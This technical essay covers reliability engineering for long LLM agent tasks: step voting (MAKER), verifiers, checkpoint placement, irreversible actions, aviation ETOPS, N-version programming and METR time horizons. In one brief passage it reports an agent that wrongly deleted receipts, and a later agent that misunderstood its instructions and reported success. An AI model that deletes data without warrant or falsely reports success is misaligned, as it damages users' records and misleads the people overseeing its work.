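Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each problem needed the previous answer. The model got every problem right in 64 chains when it solved each chain in one call, and in 65 when it used one call per problem with the full history in each prompt. It solved all 70 when it used one call per problem with only the necessary information in the prompt and a verifier after each answer. Splitting the task therefore made almost no difference until the researchers also shortened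 the history and added checks.

### How MAKER works

MAKER is the method that Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the Towers of Hanoi. It works as follows.

1. Make a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history.
2. Ask for the next move and the position that results from it.
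3. Discard any reply that is too long or doesn't follow the required format, and sample again.
4. Count identical replies, and keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. Pass the winning position on to the next call.

To calculate how reliable a step becomes, suppose that there is only one possible wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. The model gives the right answer with probability p and the wrong one with probability q. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has received j + k votes, and that particular sequence of votes has probability pʲ⁺ᵏqʲ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲqʲ⁺ᵏ. The second probability is (q/p)ᵏ times the first. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the wrong answer wins (q/p)ᵏ times as often as the right one, and

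probability that the step is right = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵏ)

With q = 0.01 and k = 3, a step fails about once in a million uses. An ordinary majority vote among five copies can also stop as soon as three agree, but its error rate is about 10q³, compared with q³ for MAKER. Waiting for a lead of three therefore adds a nine with hardly any extra calls, because the first three replies usually agree.

### Longer tasks need only a few more votes

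A task of n steps fails with a probability of about n × (q/p)ᵏ, as long as this number is small. To keep it below some limit δ, the lead must be at least

k = ln(n/δ) / ln(p/q)

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, raising k by one allows a task about 99 times as long. The table shows the k needed for a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

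| Error rate of one reply | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The total number of calls grows in proportion to n × ln n. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, no method that only samples each step can avoid the ln n factor. A perfect verifier at each step removes this factor, because the system can then stop sampling a step once it gets a right answer.

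Voting takes much more compute when subtasks are larger. A call that carries out m steps gets them all right with probability pᵐ, and most wrong replies differ from one another, so they add calls without bringing the vote to an end. Apart from a small saving in k, the compute per step rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With a 1% error rate per step, this adds 9% for blocks of 10 steps, but it multiplies the compute by 2.7 for blocks of 100 and by about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000. The model also has to reread the instructions on every call, which this factor leaves out, so blocks of a few steps may take less compute than single steps in practice.

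### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that erred about once in 1,000 moves and had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gave k = 3. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error.

Most moves needed only three valid replies, but move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong replies the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and proposed an illegal move. Both contained the same move but listed the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, the wrong votes would have added up and the right answer might have lost. A few lines of code that check whether a move is legal would have rejected both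 replies.

The rule for discarding replies mattered mainly because it reduced shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two replies were both wrong. If failures had been independent, there should have been one or two such moves in the whole run. There were many more when a lenient program repaired badly formatted replies, and fewer when the system discarded them.

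An earlier test was too small to reveal the dependence between errors that appeared in the full run. It ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move failed both times, which suggested that the errors were independent. But each run had only about ten errors, so even a common-cause share of 10% would have produced only about one joint failure.

### What the puzzle made easy

The puzzle met several conditions that many real tasks don't. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extensions.

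| What MAKER needs | How the puzzle provided it | Proposed extension |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy and a list of steps | The prompt contained a rule for choosing every move | Let agents split the task, and vote on how to split it |
| Answers that a program can compare | Two replies counted as equal only if they matched exactly | Let a model judge whether two answers mean the same |
| A right answer that is more common than any wrong one | This held on every move | Reword the prompts or use different models |

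Using a model to compare answers adds a voter that can fail. For a million-step task to have a 90% chance of success, the voter's error rate would have to be below one in ten million steps, even if everything else worked perfectly.

Meyerson and colleagues say they used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether models can carry out a very long plan. They did not need the solution itself, which is their reply to the possible objection that a short program can find it without a language model. Cognizant, the company behind the work, takes the same view in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), which names planning and generating ideas as the next step.

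They made limited progress toward that with multiplication. Agents based on GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem, voted on the proposals and then voted on the answers. With enough votes, the agents solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. They had to find the steps themselves, but the answers were still exact numbers.

Results have been worse on less regular work. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive computer tasks, such as filing expense receipts, and found that splitting the work into subtasks was counterproductive on its own. In one run, the agent on the fifth subtask deleted receipts it wrongly thought were incorrect, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The next agent started from the damaged records, misunderstood its instructions and reported success. The system had no vote or check between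 subtasks, so the result shows only that splitting a task is not enough.

Voting on each step isn't possible when two correct runs can take different routes. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a model compare complete runs instead. The model is instructed to find the steps where the runs disagree and check what the tools returned there. One run with clear evidence from a tool counts for more than several that reached a different answer by reasoning alone.

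### One wrong answer that always wins

MAKER's formula gives every step the same error rate. Suppose instead that on one step in 100,000, the model always gives the same wrong answer. A million-step task contains about ten such steps on average, and it succeeds only if it happens to contain none. The probability of that is

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−10

or about one in 22,000. No value of k improves it, because every additional sample votes for the same wrong answer. For a 90% chance of success, such steps would have to be rarer than about one in 9.5 million.

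If the model errs once in 1,000 steps overall, these steps account for only 1% of its errors. A common-cause share that small would hardly matter in a short task, because voting could still add up to two nines. It is also hard to detect beforehand, since a test on 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no such step.

Steps on which the model is only sometimes wrong are less dangerous, as long as the right answer remains the more common one.

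| Share of samples that are right | Step succeeds with k = 3 | Step succeeds with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

More votes help in the first row and hurt in the second. The error-free run suggests that steps like those in the second row occur less than about once in 350,000 moves for this model, puzzle and prompt. For another task, a developer would have to measure this rate again or add a verifier that doesn't share the model's mistakes.

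### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors on different steps can also depend on one another. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues showed that a model's earlier mistakes can lead to new ones. Larger models had this problem too, but removing older turns from the prompt helped. Asking the models to recheck their previous answers worked less well, because the rechecking filled up the prompt and introduced new arithmetic errors.

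Voting on every turn also gained little in their experiment, while it worked almost perfectly in MAKER, the system built by Meyerson and colleagues. One likely reason is that the model generated every sample from the same history, including any earlier mistakes. MAKER gives the model only the current position on each call, and the model explains its reasoning before it gives a move.

Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They found this pattern in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (shopping tasks) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgement.

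An agent can avoid some of these failures by passing on a short, checked record of the current state instead of the whole history. This works only if the record contains everything later steps need. If it leaves out the traveller's budget, for example, the agent may later book a hotel that is too expensive.

Error rates also differ between steps. In a separate test on chains of calculations, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in a chain. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the risk in a long text lies in a few key decisions, so reliability falls more slowly with length than the pⁿ rule predicts. They combine earlier findings about tokens, including that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. They have not measured the error rates of key and ordinary tokens on a common benchmark,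 and agents' steps may behave differently from tokens.

If risk is concentrated in this way, a few well-placed checks can prevent most failures. Suppose that 10 steps out of 1,000 fail 5% of the time and the others fail once in 100,000. The whole task then succeeds 59% of the time. If each of those 10 steps gets a check that catches and corrects nine in ten errors, the success rate rises to 94%. Putting the same 10 checks on ordinary steps would leave it at about 59%.

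### When checks cover overlapping groups of steps

Some checks apply to several steps at once. A test may show that three parts of a program don't work together, but not which one is at fault. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses such checks with the mathematics of error-correcting codes. It divides a task into many small claims, such as "step 3 of the proof is valid". Agents judge individual claims, and verifiers test whether a group of claims is entirely correct. If an agent abstains, a verifier returns no result, or a message between them gets lost, the analysis treats it as an erasure.

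Some check results can fill in missing judgements. If a check on steps 1, 2 and 3 passes, all three are valid. If it fails and other agents have confirmed steps 1 and 2, the error must be in step 3. But if nobody has judged steps 2 and 3 and no other check covers them, the failed check can't show which of them is wrong. Coding theorists call such a group of unresolved steps a stopping set. Further rounds of discussion can't resolve it, but a new check that covers only one of the two steps can.

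Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik calculate the share of claims that stay unresolved in large random networks, and they find a threshold for recovery, as there is for other codes. Abstentions, failed verifiers and lost messages affect it in different ways, so a designer has to find out which of them limits the system before trying to improve one.

The analysis assumes that every judgement an agent or verifier returns is correct, so it is better suited to proof checkers that sometimes time out than to language models that are confidently wrong. It also leaves out correlated failures. Within those limits, it implies that every step an agent might leave unjudged should belong to at least one check that contains none of the other doubtful steps.

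### How often to check

If an agent can return to its last checkpoint, the best interval between checks depends on the price of a check and the error rate. Suppose that a perfect check costs as much as C steps and the agent runs one after every m steps. A block of m steps is right with probability pᵐ, so it takes 1/pᵐ attempts on average, each of which costs m + C. When q is small, the cost per useful step is about

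1 + C/m + mq

The second term is the cost of checking, and the third is the cost of repeating failed blocks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(C/q)

If a check takes as much work as one step and each step has a 1% chance of error (q), the best interval between checks is about 10 steps. Cutting q to 0.1% lengthens the interval only to about 30 steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested this rule on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. GPT-6 Astra got 4.9% of the steps wrong, and each check took 0.87 times as much work as a step, so the rule gave a best interval of about four steps. Assuming perfect checks, the full formula gives total work equal to 24 steps for this interval, compared with 32 for checking after every step and 38 for checking only at the end. In the experiment, checking every four steps took as much work as 25 steps, and 99 of 100 chains ended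 correctly, compared with 51 of 100 similar chains without checks.

Checking took unusually little work in the experiment because ordinary code had combined each block of calculations into a single formula. In many tasks, checking four steps takes four times as much work as checking one. In those tasks, waiting to check several steps at once saves no work, so the agent should check after every step.

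### Steps that differ in risk

When steps differ, equal intervals between checks are not the best choice. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing checks when a person supervises an agent. The method uses the success rate of each step and the time needed to check the work, find an error and repeat the lost steps. It calculates the best next checkpoint from every possible starting point, working backward from the end of the task.

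In a study with 48 people, this schedule reduced the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it. The agents were simulated, with fixed speeds and planted errors, so the method had better estimates than it would have in real use. The method also assumes that people find every error. In an earlier trial by Zhou and colleagues with real agents, participants failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 tasks.

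A simpler calculation shows whether a particular check is worth running. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out that checking a step's input removes only the errors that earlier steps passed on. The value of the check is roughly the probability that the input is wrong, times the share of errors the check catches, times the loss from a failure. If the input is wrong 2% of the time, the check catches 80% of errors, and a failure is as bad as losing 1,000 steps of work, the check is worth running if it takes less than about 16 steps. If most errors arise in the step itself, even a perfect check of its input has little value.

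### Steps that an agent can't undo

The formula for the interval assumes that the agent can undo everything since the last checkpoint. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. An agent can repeat a search without harm and restore a file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that someone has read.

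Some actions fall between these extremes because an agent can compensate for them, such as a hotel booking it can cancel for a fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares a compensating action for every step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Few agents do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, found that the rarest kind of rollback is the ability to undo outside effects such as payments.

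An undo command alone doesn't make an action reversible. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), the agent also needs a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a recovery procedure that someone has tested. The procedure must not erase later work, and the action must have no permanent effects elsewhere. A developer should treat an action that fails any of these conditions as irreversible and place a check before it, even if the next regular check isn't due.

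Suppose an agent arranges a business trip in 40 steps, each with an error rate of 0.5%, and a check costs as much as one step. The first 39 steps search for flights and fill in forms, and the last one pays for a ticket that the traveller can't return. The best interval between checks is about 14 steps, so the agent checks its work after steps 14 and 28. The next regular check would come after step 42, when the agent has already paid. The chance of an error between the last check and the end of step 39 is 5.4%. If a wrong ticket costs as much as 500 steps and a check catches nine errors in ten, a check before the payment is worth about 24 steps. That check should cover the finished payment request, including the amount and the traveller's name, because a check of the earlier steps alone would miss a mistake in the request.

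## Improving the component instead

Votes, verifiers and retries add work every time a system is used. Improving the component takes effort mostly before the system is used, and it can remove failures that no amount of redundancy would catch.

### What a better component offers

If 10% of a component's failures affect every copy at once, voting adds at most one nine. Removing the shared cause lifts that limit. Google's physicists did this by changing the aluminium in their qubits, which helped lower an error floor by about four nines.

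A better component also doesn't need a voter, which would add its own failures to the system's. It works on tasks where a program can't compare two answers, such as writing a legal brief, and nobody has to wait for other copies to finish. Every product that uses the component benefits from the improvement, while voting helps only the system it is built into.

However, each improvement may take more work than the last, because engineers usually fix the most common faults first and the remaining ones take longer to find. A fault that occurs once in a million uses may take millions of uses to show up.

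It is also hard to predict how much a redesign or a new training run will change q for a particular job. The voting formulas let a developer estimate the benefit of extra copies before adding them, although shared failures usually make the estimate too optimistic. No comparable formula exists for improving the component. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. The two models in the title were roughly level on Epoch's general index of capability, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on these tasks. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

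### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

US rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they can hold on one engine. Aircraft with three or four engines had no such limit, so airlines used them on long ocean routes. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed the rule under the ETOPS ("extended operations") program. The agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 minutes in 1988, and routes even farther from airports in 2007.

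Each extension required engines that shut down less often in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the shutdown rate limits for diversions of 120 and 180 minutes, and CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations, gives the limit for longer diversions.

| Longest flight to an airport | Most shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Engine-hours per shutdown | Independent double failures per billion flight hours |
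|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 | 2.4 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.8 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If each engine shuts down at a rate of r per hour, one of the two shuts down at a rate of 2r. The other then shuts down during a diversion of D hours with probability rD, so both shut down at a rate of 2r²D per flight hour. This ignores the extra strain on the remaining engine. By this measure, the risk fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level while the permitted distance doubled.

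Before ETOPS, the FAA had considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. Two decades of work had added only about 0.3 nines to the engines, but the risk of losing both engines depends on the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the rate cuts that risk to a quarter.

The method was to find the cause of every shutdown and remove it from the whole fleet. According to the FAA's *Appendix K*, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before it can be approved based on its service record. The manufacturer also has to list corrective actions for past failures, and airlines have to carry them out. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced another path to approval that let the manufacturer show instead, through analysis and tests, that a new design doesn't repeat the flaws of earlier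 ones.

Fuel savings could repay the investment. EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, reports that a twin-engine Boeing 767 burned 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than a three-engine Lockheed TriStar on the same route. The airline TWA spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to meet the 120-minute standard. If fuel cost a dollar a gallon, the savings would cover that in about 2,500 flying hours. Twin-engine ETOPS flights worldwide rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

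Regulators did not give up redundancy. A twin still has a second engine that can carry it to an airport, and the FAA also required:

- at least three independent electrical generators
- an auxiliary power unit that starts after hours in the cold at high altitude
- cargo fire suppression that lasts for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes
- suitable airports along the route, and enough fuel to reach them after a failure.

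In 2007 the FAA extended some of these requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on the most remote routes, because extra engines don't protect against every emergency. Of 73 losses of cabin pressure on Boeing aircraft between 1980 and 2000, 33 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. After losing pressure, an aircraft has to fly low, where it burns more fuel. Boeing calculated that a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight could lose pressure too far from both its origin and its destination to reach either.

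Shared causes of failure also matter more as engines improve. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a four-hour diversion, shared causes become as dangerous as independent failures if they account for one shutdown in 12,500. The FAA describes two twin-engine aircraft that landed without any engine power, one in 1983 after the ground crew had loaded too little fuel and one in 2001 after a fuel leak. With four engines, both aircraft would still have lost all power. The remedy was an alert that warns the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert.

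### One good program or three ordinary ones

Software engineers had a similar choice, but the evidence is less clear. In "N-version design versus one good version" (1997), Les Hatton compared a majority vote among three programs of ordinary quality with a single program that received all the effort. He concluded that the three programs were the better investment, even though they sometimes fail together, and that their advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

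Suppose a system of three ordinary programs that vote is R times as reliable as one such program, while spending the whole budget on one program makes that program G times as reliable. Three programs are better if R is greater than G. Hatton's argument depends on R increasing as the programs improve.

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested this on two data sets. The first came from Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs. Removing the worst programs one by one imitates a better development process.

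| Worst programs removed | Failures per million inputs, single program | Failures per million inputs, trio | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 8 | 83 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

R fell at first but then rose well above its starting value, as Hatton had expected. The other data came from a NASA experiment that tested 20 programs in six conditions with simulated sensor failures. There, R tended to be lower when the programs were more reliable. It was 64 and 12 in the two conditions where single programs failed most often, and 2.1 in the condition where they failed least.

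Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their modelling showed that R could rise or fall, and they rejected Hatton's claim that several versions are always the better investment.

The common-cause share c partly explains why R can rise or fall, because R can never exceed 1/c. If better development removes shared and individual mistakes in the same proportion, c stays the same and R rises towards 1/c. If it removes mostly individual mistakes, shared ones make up more of what remains, so c rises and R can fall.

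*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites a 2001 article in which Lui Sha compared spending a budget on one program with splitting it among three, and almost always preferred the single program. That choice is right only if the larger budget improves the program's reliability by more than voting would. To match the vote among all of Knight and Leveson's programs, the larger budget would have to make a single program 19 times as reliable. In NASA's most reliable condition, just over twice as reliable would be enough. Neither experiment measured how much a larger budget improves reliability, so we can't tell from their data which approach is better.

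### What a better model is worth when steps get a vote

A developer can measure a language model's error rate and price per call. Under MAKER's voting method, in which an answer wins a step once it is k votes ahead, the developer can use these measurements to calculate the price per call at which a better model's higher price is offset by the fewer votes it needs.

Each call adds a vote for the right answer with probability p and for the wrong one with probability q, so the right answer's lead grows by an average of p − q = 1 − 2q votes per call. Reaching a lead of k takes about k/(1 − 2q) calls. The table gives the results for a task of a million steps with a 90% chance of success. The last column gives the highest price per call, relative to that of the model that errs 1% of the time, at which each model still costs less for the whole task.

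| Error rate of one call | k | Calls per step | Break-even price per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10.0 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 4 | 4.08 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.01 | 1.36 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.00001% | 1 | 1.00 | 4.08 |

A model that errs a tenth as often is worth only 36% more per call, because the cheaper model needs only one more vote per step. Even a model with seven nines, which needs no voting, is worth only about four times the price of a model with two nines.

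Some improvements save almost nothing because k, the required lead, is a whole number. Models that err 0.4% and 0.1% of the time both need a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues recommend the model with the lowest price divided by p, but their full formula is a safer guide because it includes k. For the models with error rates of 1% and 0.1%, the shortcut would put the break-even price at 1.01 instead of 1.36.

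A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it writes long explanations. When Meyerson and colleagues compared models for the Towers of Hanoi, GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected price for the whole task, although GPT-4.1 nano had the cheapest tokens among the commercial models and o3-mini made the fewest errors. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they had made no errors, because the task needed more than a million calls.

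### When a shared error reverses the verdict

These prices hold only if more votes can correct every error. Suppose the cheap model errs on 1% of steps, and on one step in a million it gives the same wrong answer every time it is run. The better model errs on 0.1% of steps and fails every time on one step in ten million. Voting can then correct all but one in 10,000 of either model's errors.

| | Cheap model, k = 4 | Better model, k = 3 |
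|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if votes can correct every error | 99% | 99.9% |
| Chance of success with the shared errors | 36% | 90% |
| Chance of success with unlimited votes | 37% | 90% |

The cheap model can't reach the 90% target at any price. If the developer needs this particular job to succeed, the better model is the only choice. If there are many different jobs and failed ones do no harm, the developer can compare the price per successful job. The better model is then worth up to 3.4 times as much per call, compared with 1.36 times before.

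The result depends on the better model making fewer shared errors as well as fewer random ones. If it still always failed on one step in a million, it would succeed only 37% of the time and save one call per step. A developer choosing between the models also has to estimate how many steps each one always gets wrong.

### How much reliability newer models have brought

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do a set of mostly software tasks, and their times determine each task's length. METR then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to its success rates. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the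 model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of error, the pⁿ rule would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon.

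| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon by the pⁿ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |

The measured 80% horizons are much shorter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Its horizon therefore mainly reflects which tasks it can do, rather than how often it makes mistakes on them.

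Few users would accept a success rate of 80%, let alone 50%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If METR's curve for GPT-5 still held at 99%, the horizon would be about 30 seconds. That extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that a model with a long 50% horizon can still be limited to much shorter tasks at two nines.

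The horizons are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March, after METR had corrected a mistake in its analysis. The true value could be from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

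Trends are easier to measure than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. According to Cotra, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of 131 days since 2023. If the pⁿ rule held, the error rate per step would halve with each doubling. A developer who can wait would then gain a nine without building anything, in almost two years at the long-run pace or about 14 months at the recent one.

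Both estimates are optimistic, because equal proportional increases in task length don't require equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

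In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Developers can train models more easily on tasks that a program can check, and verifiers and retries also work best on these tasks. Training and error correction therefore both help less with work that requires judgement.

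Tasks inside companies may also be harder than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR's 80% horizon with data OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam derived the estimates from a general capability index, and the companies didn't use METR's tasks.

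Rabanser and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion about reliability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The models' accuracy rose substantially, but their overall reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on a set of customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

Newer models may still fail less often than older ones, because the score deliberately leaves out accuracy. It combines consistency, robustness to changes in the task, and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. For a task that a model solves with probability p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)². A model that always fails the task scores 1, and one that solves it four times in five scores only 0.36. The consistency score can therefore fall before it rises again as a model learns to solve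 a task. The number of nines depends only on the rate of failures per use.

### Knowing when not to answer

A component can also improve by reporting its failures instead of guessing, which turns errors into erasures. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm looks at the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

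| Model | Guessed when it had no right answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first figure comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The figures don't show which model knows the most, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. They are for factual questions, so a developer would have to measure the rate again for an agent's steps.

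Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. On the remaining questions, the first guesses 59% of the time instead of declining to answer, and the second guesses 4% of the time. The first then gives a wrong answer to 5.9% of all questions and the second to 0.4%, a difference of 1.2 nines in silent errors at the same accuracy.

Voting increases the difference. The next table assumes that the three copies of each model fail independently and that wrong answers always match. The system ignores copies that decline to answer, follows the majority of the others, and declines if there is a tie.

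| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the system | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Wrong answers from the system | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| No answer | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The second trio gives about 65 times fewer wrong answers. It also gives more right ones, because one correct answer is enough when the other two copies decline to answer. Failures shared across copies would reduce both gains, but if all three copies lack the same fact, three refusals do less harm than three identical guesses.

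To decline the right questions, a model has to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of those ratings. Ratings are well calibrated if tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and they discriminate well if successful tasks get higher ratings than failed ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

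Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. A developer who relies on a model to decline should therefore measure discrimination on the actual job. To do this, the developer can sort graded answers by stated confidence and count the errors above the proposed cutoff.

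## Showing that a nine has been gained

A developer who has added voting, a verifier or a better model can confirm the gain only by counting failures, which become rarer as the system becomes more reliable.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails on each use with probability q, independently of its other uses, it gets through n uses without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

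(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing three nines therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing five nines takes about 300,000.

A system that fails a few times can still meet the target, but it needs a longer test.

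| Failures in n trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials for three nines | Trials for five nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 | 1,700,000 |

Short tests reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses fails half as often as three nines allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Its chance of failing at most 10 times in 17,000 trials is 76%. The tester should choose the length beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a lucky pass more likely.

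Adding a nine means failing a tenth as often as the old system, so both systems need testing. If both run the same number of trials and the new one never fails, the old one must fail at least 32 times to show a tenfold improvement with 95% confidence. If the old system fails once in 100 uses, that takes about 3,200 trials of each.

Fixing a fault during the test changes the system, so the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a worse fault. They also give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Increasing the system's average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took almost 12 times as much total testing, because the faults that caused failures most often had shown up first.

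### Why redundancy doesn't shorten the test

Redundancy seems to reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a system has two channels and fails only if both fail. If 3,000 clean trials of each channel show that each fails less than once in 1,000 uses, multiplying the two rates gives less than one system failure in a million uses. Six thousand trials then seem to replace three million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how engineers use this multiplication to claim far higher reliability than they could measure in a laboratory.

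Multiplying the channels' failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. To show directly that they fail together less than once in a million uses, a tester has to run both on about three million inputs, which amounts to testing the whole system. A smaller test can easily miss a serious dependence. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and a tenth of those failures affect both, the system fails once in 10,000 uses, 100 times as often as claimed. Yet a test of both channels on 3,000 inputs has a 74% chance of showing no joint failure.

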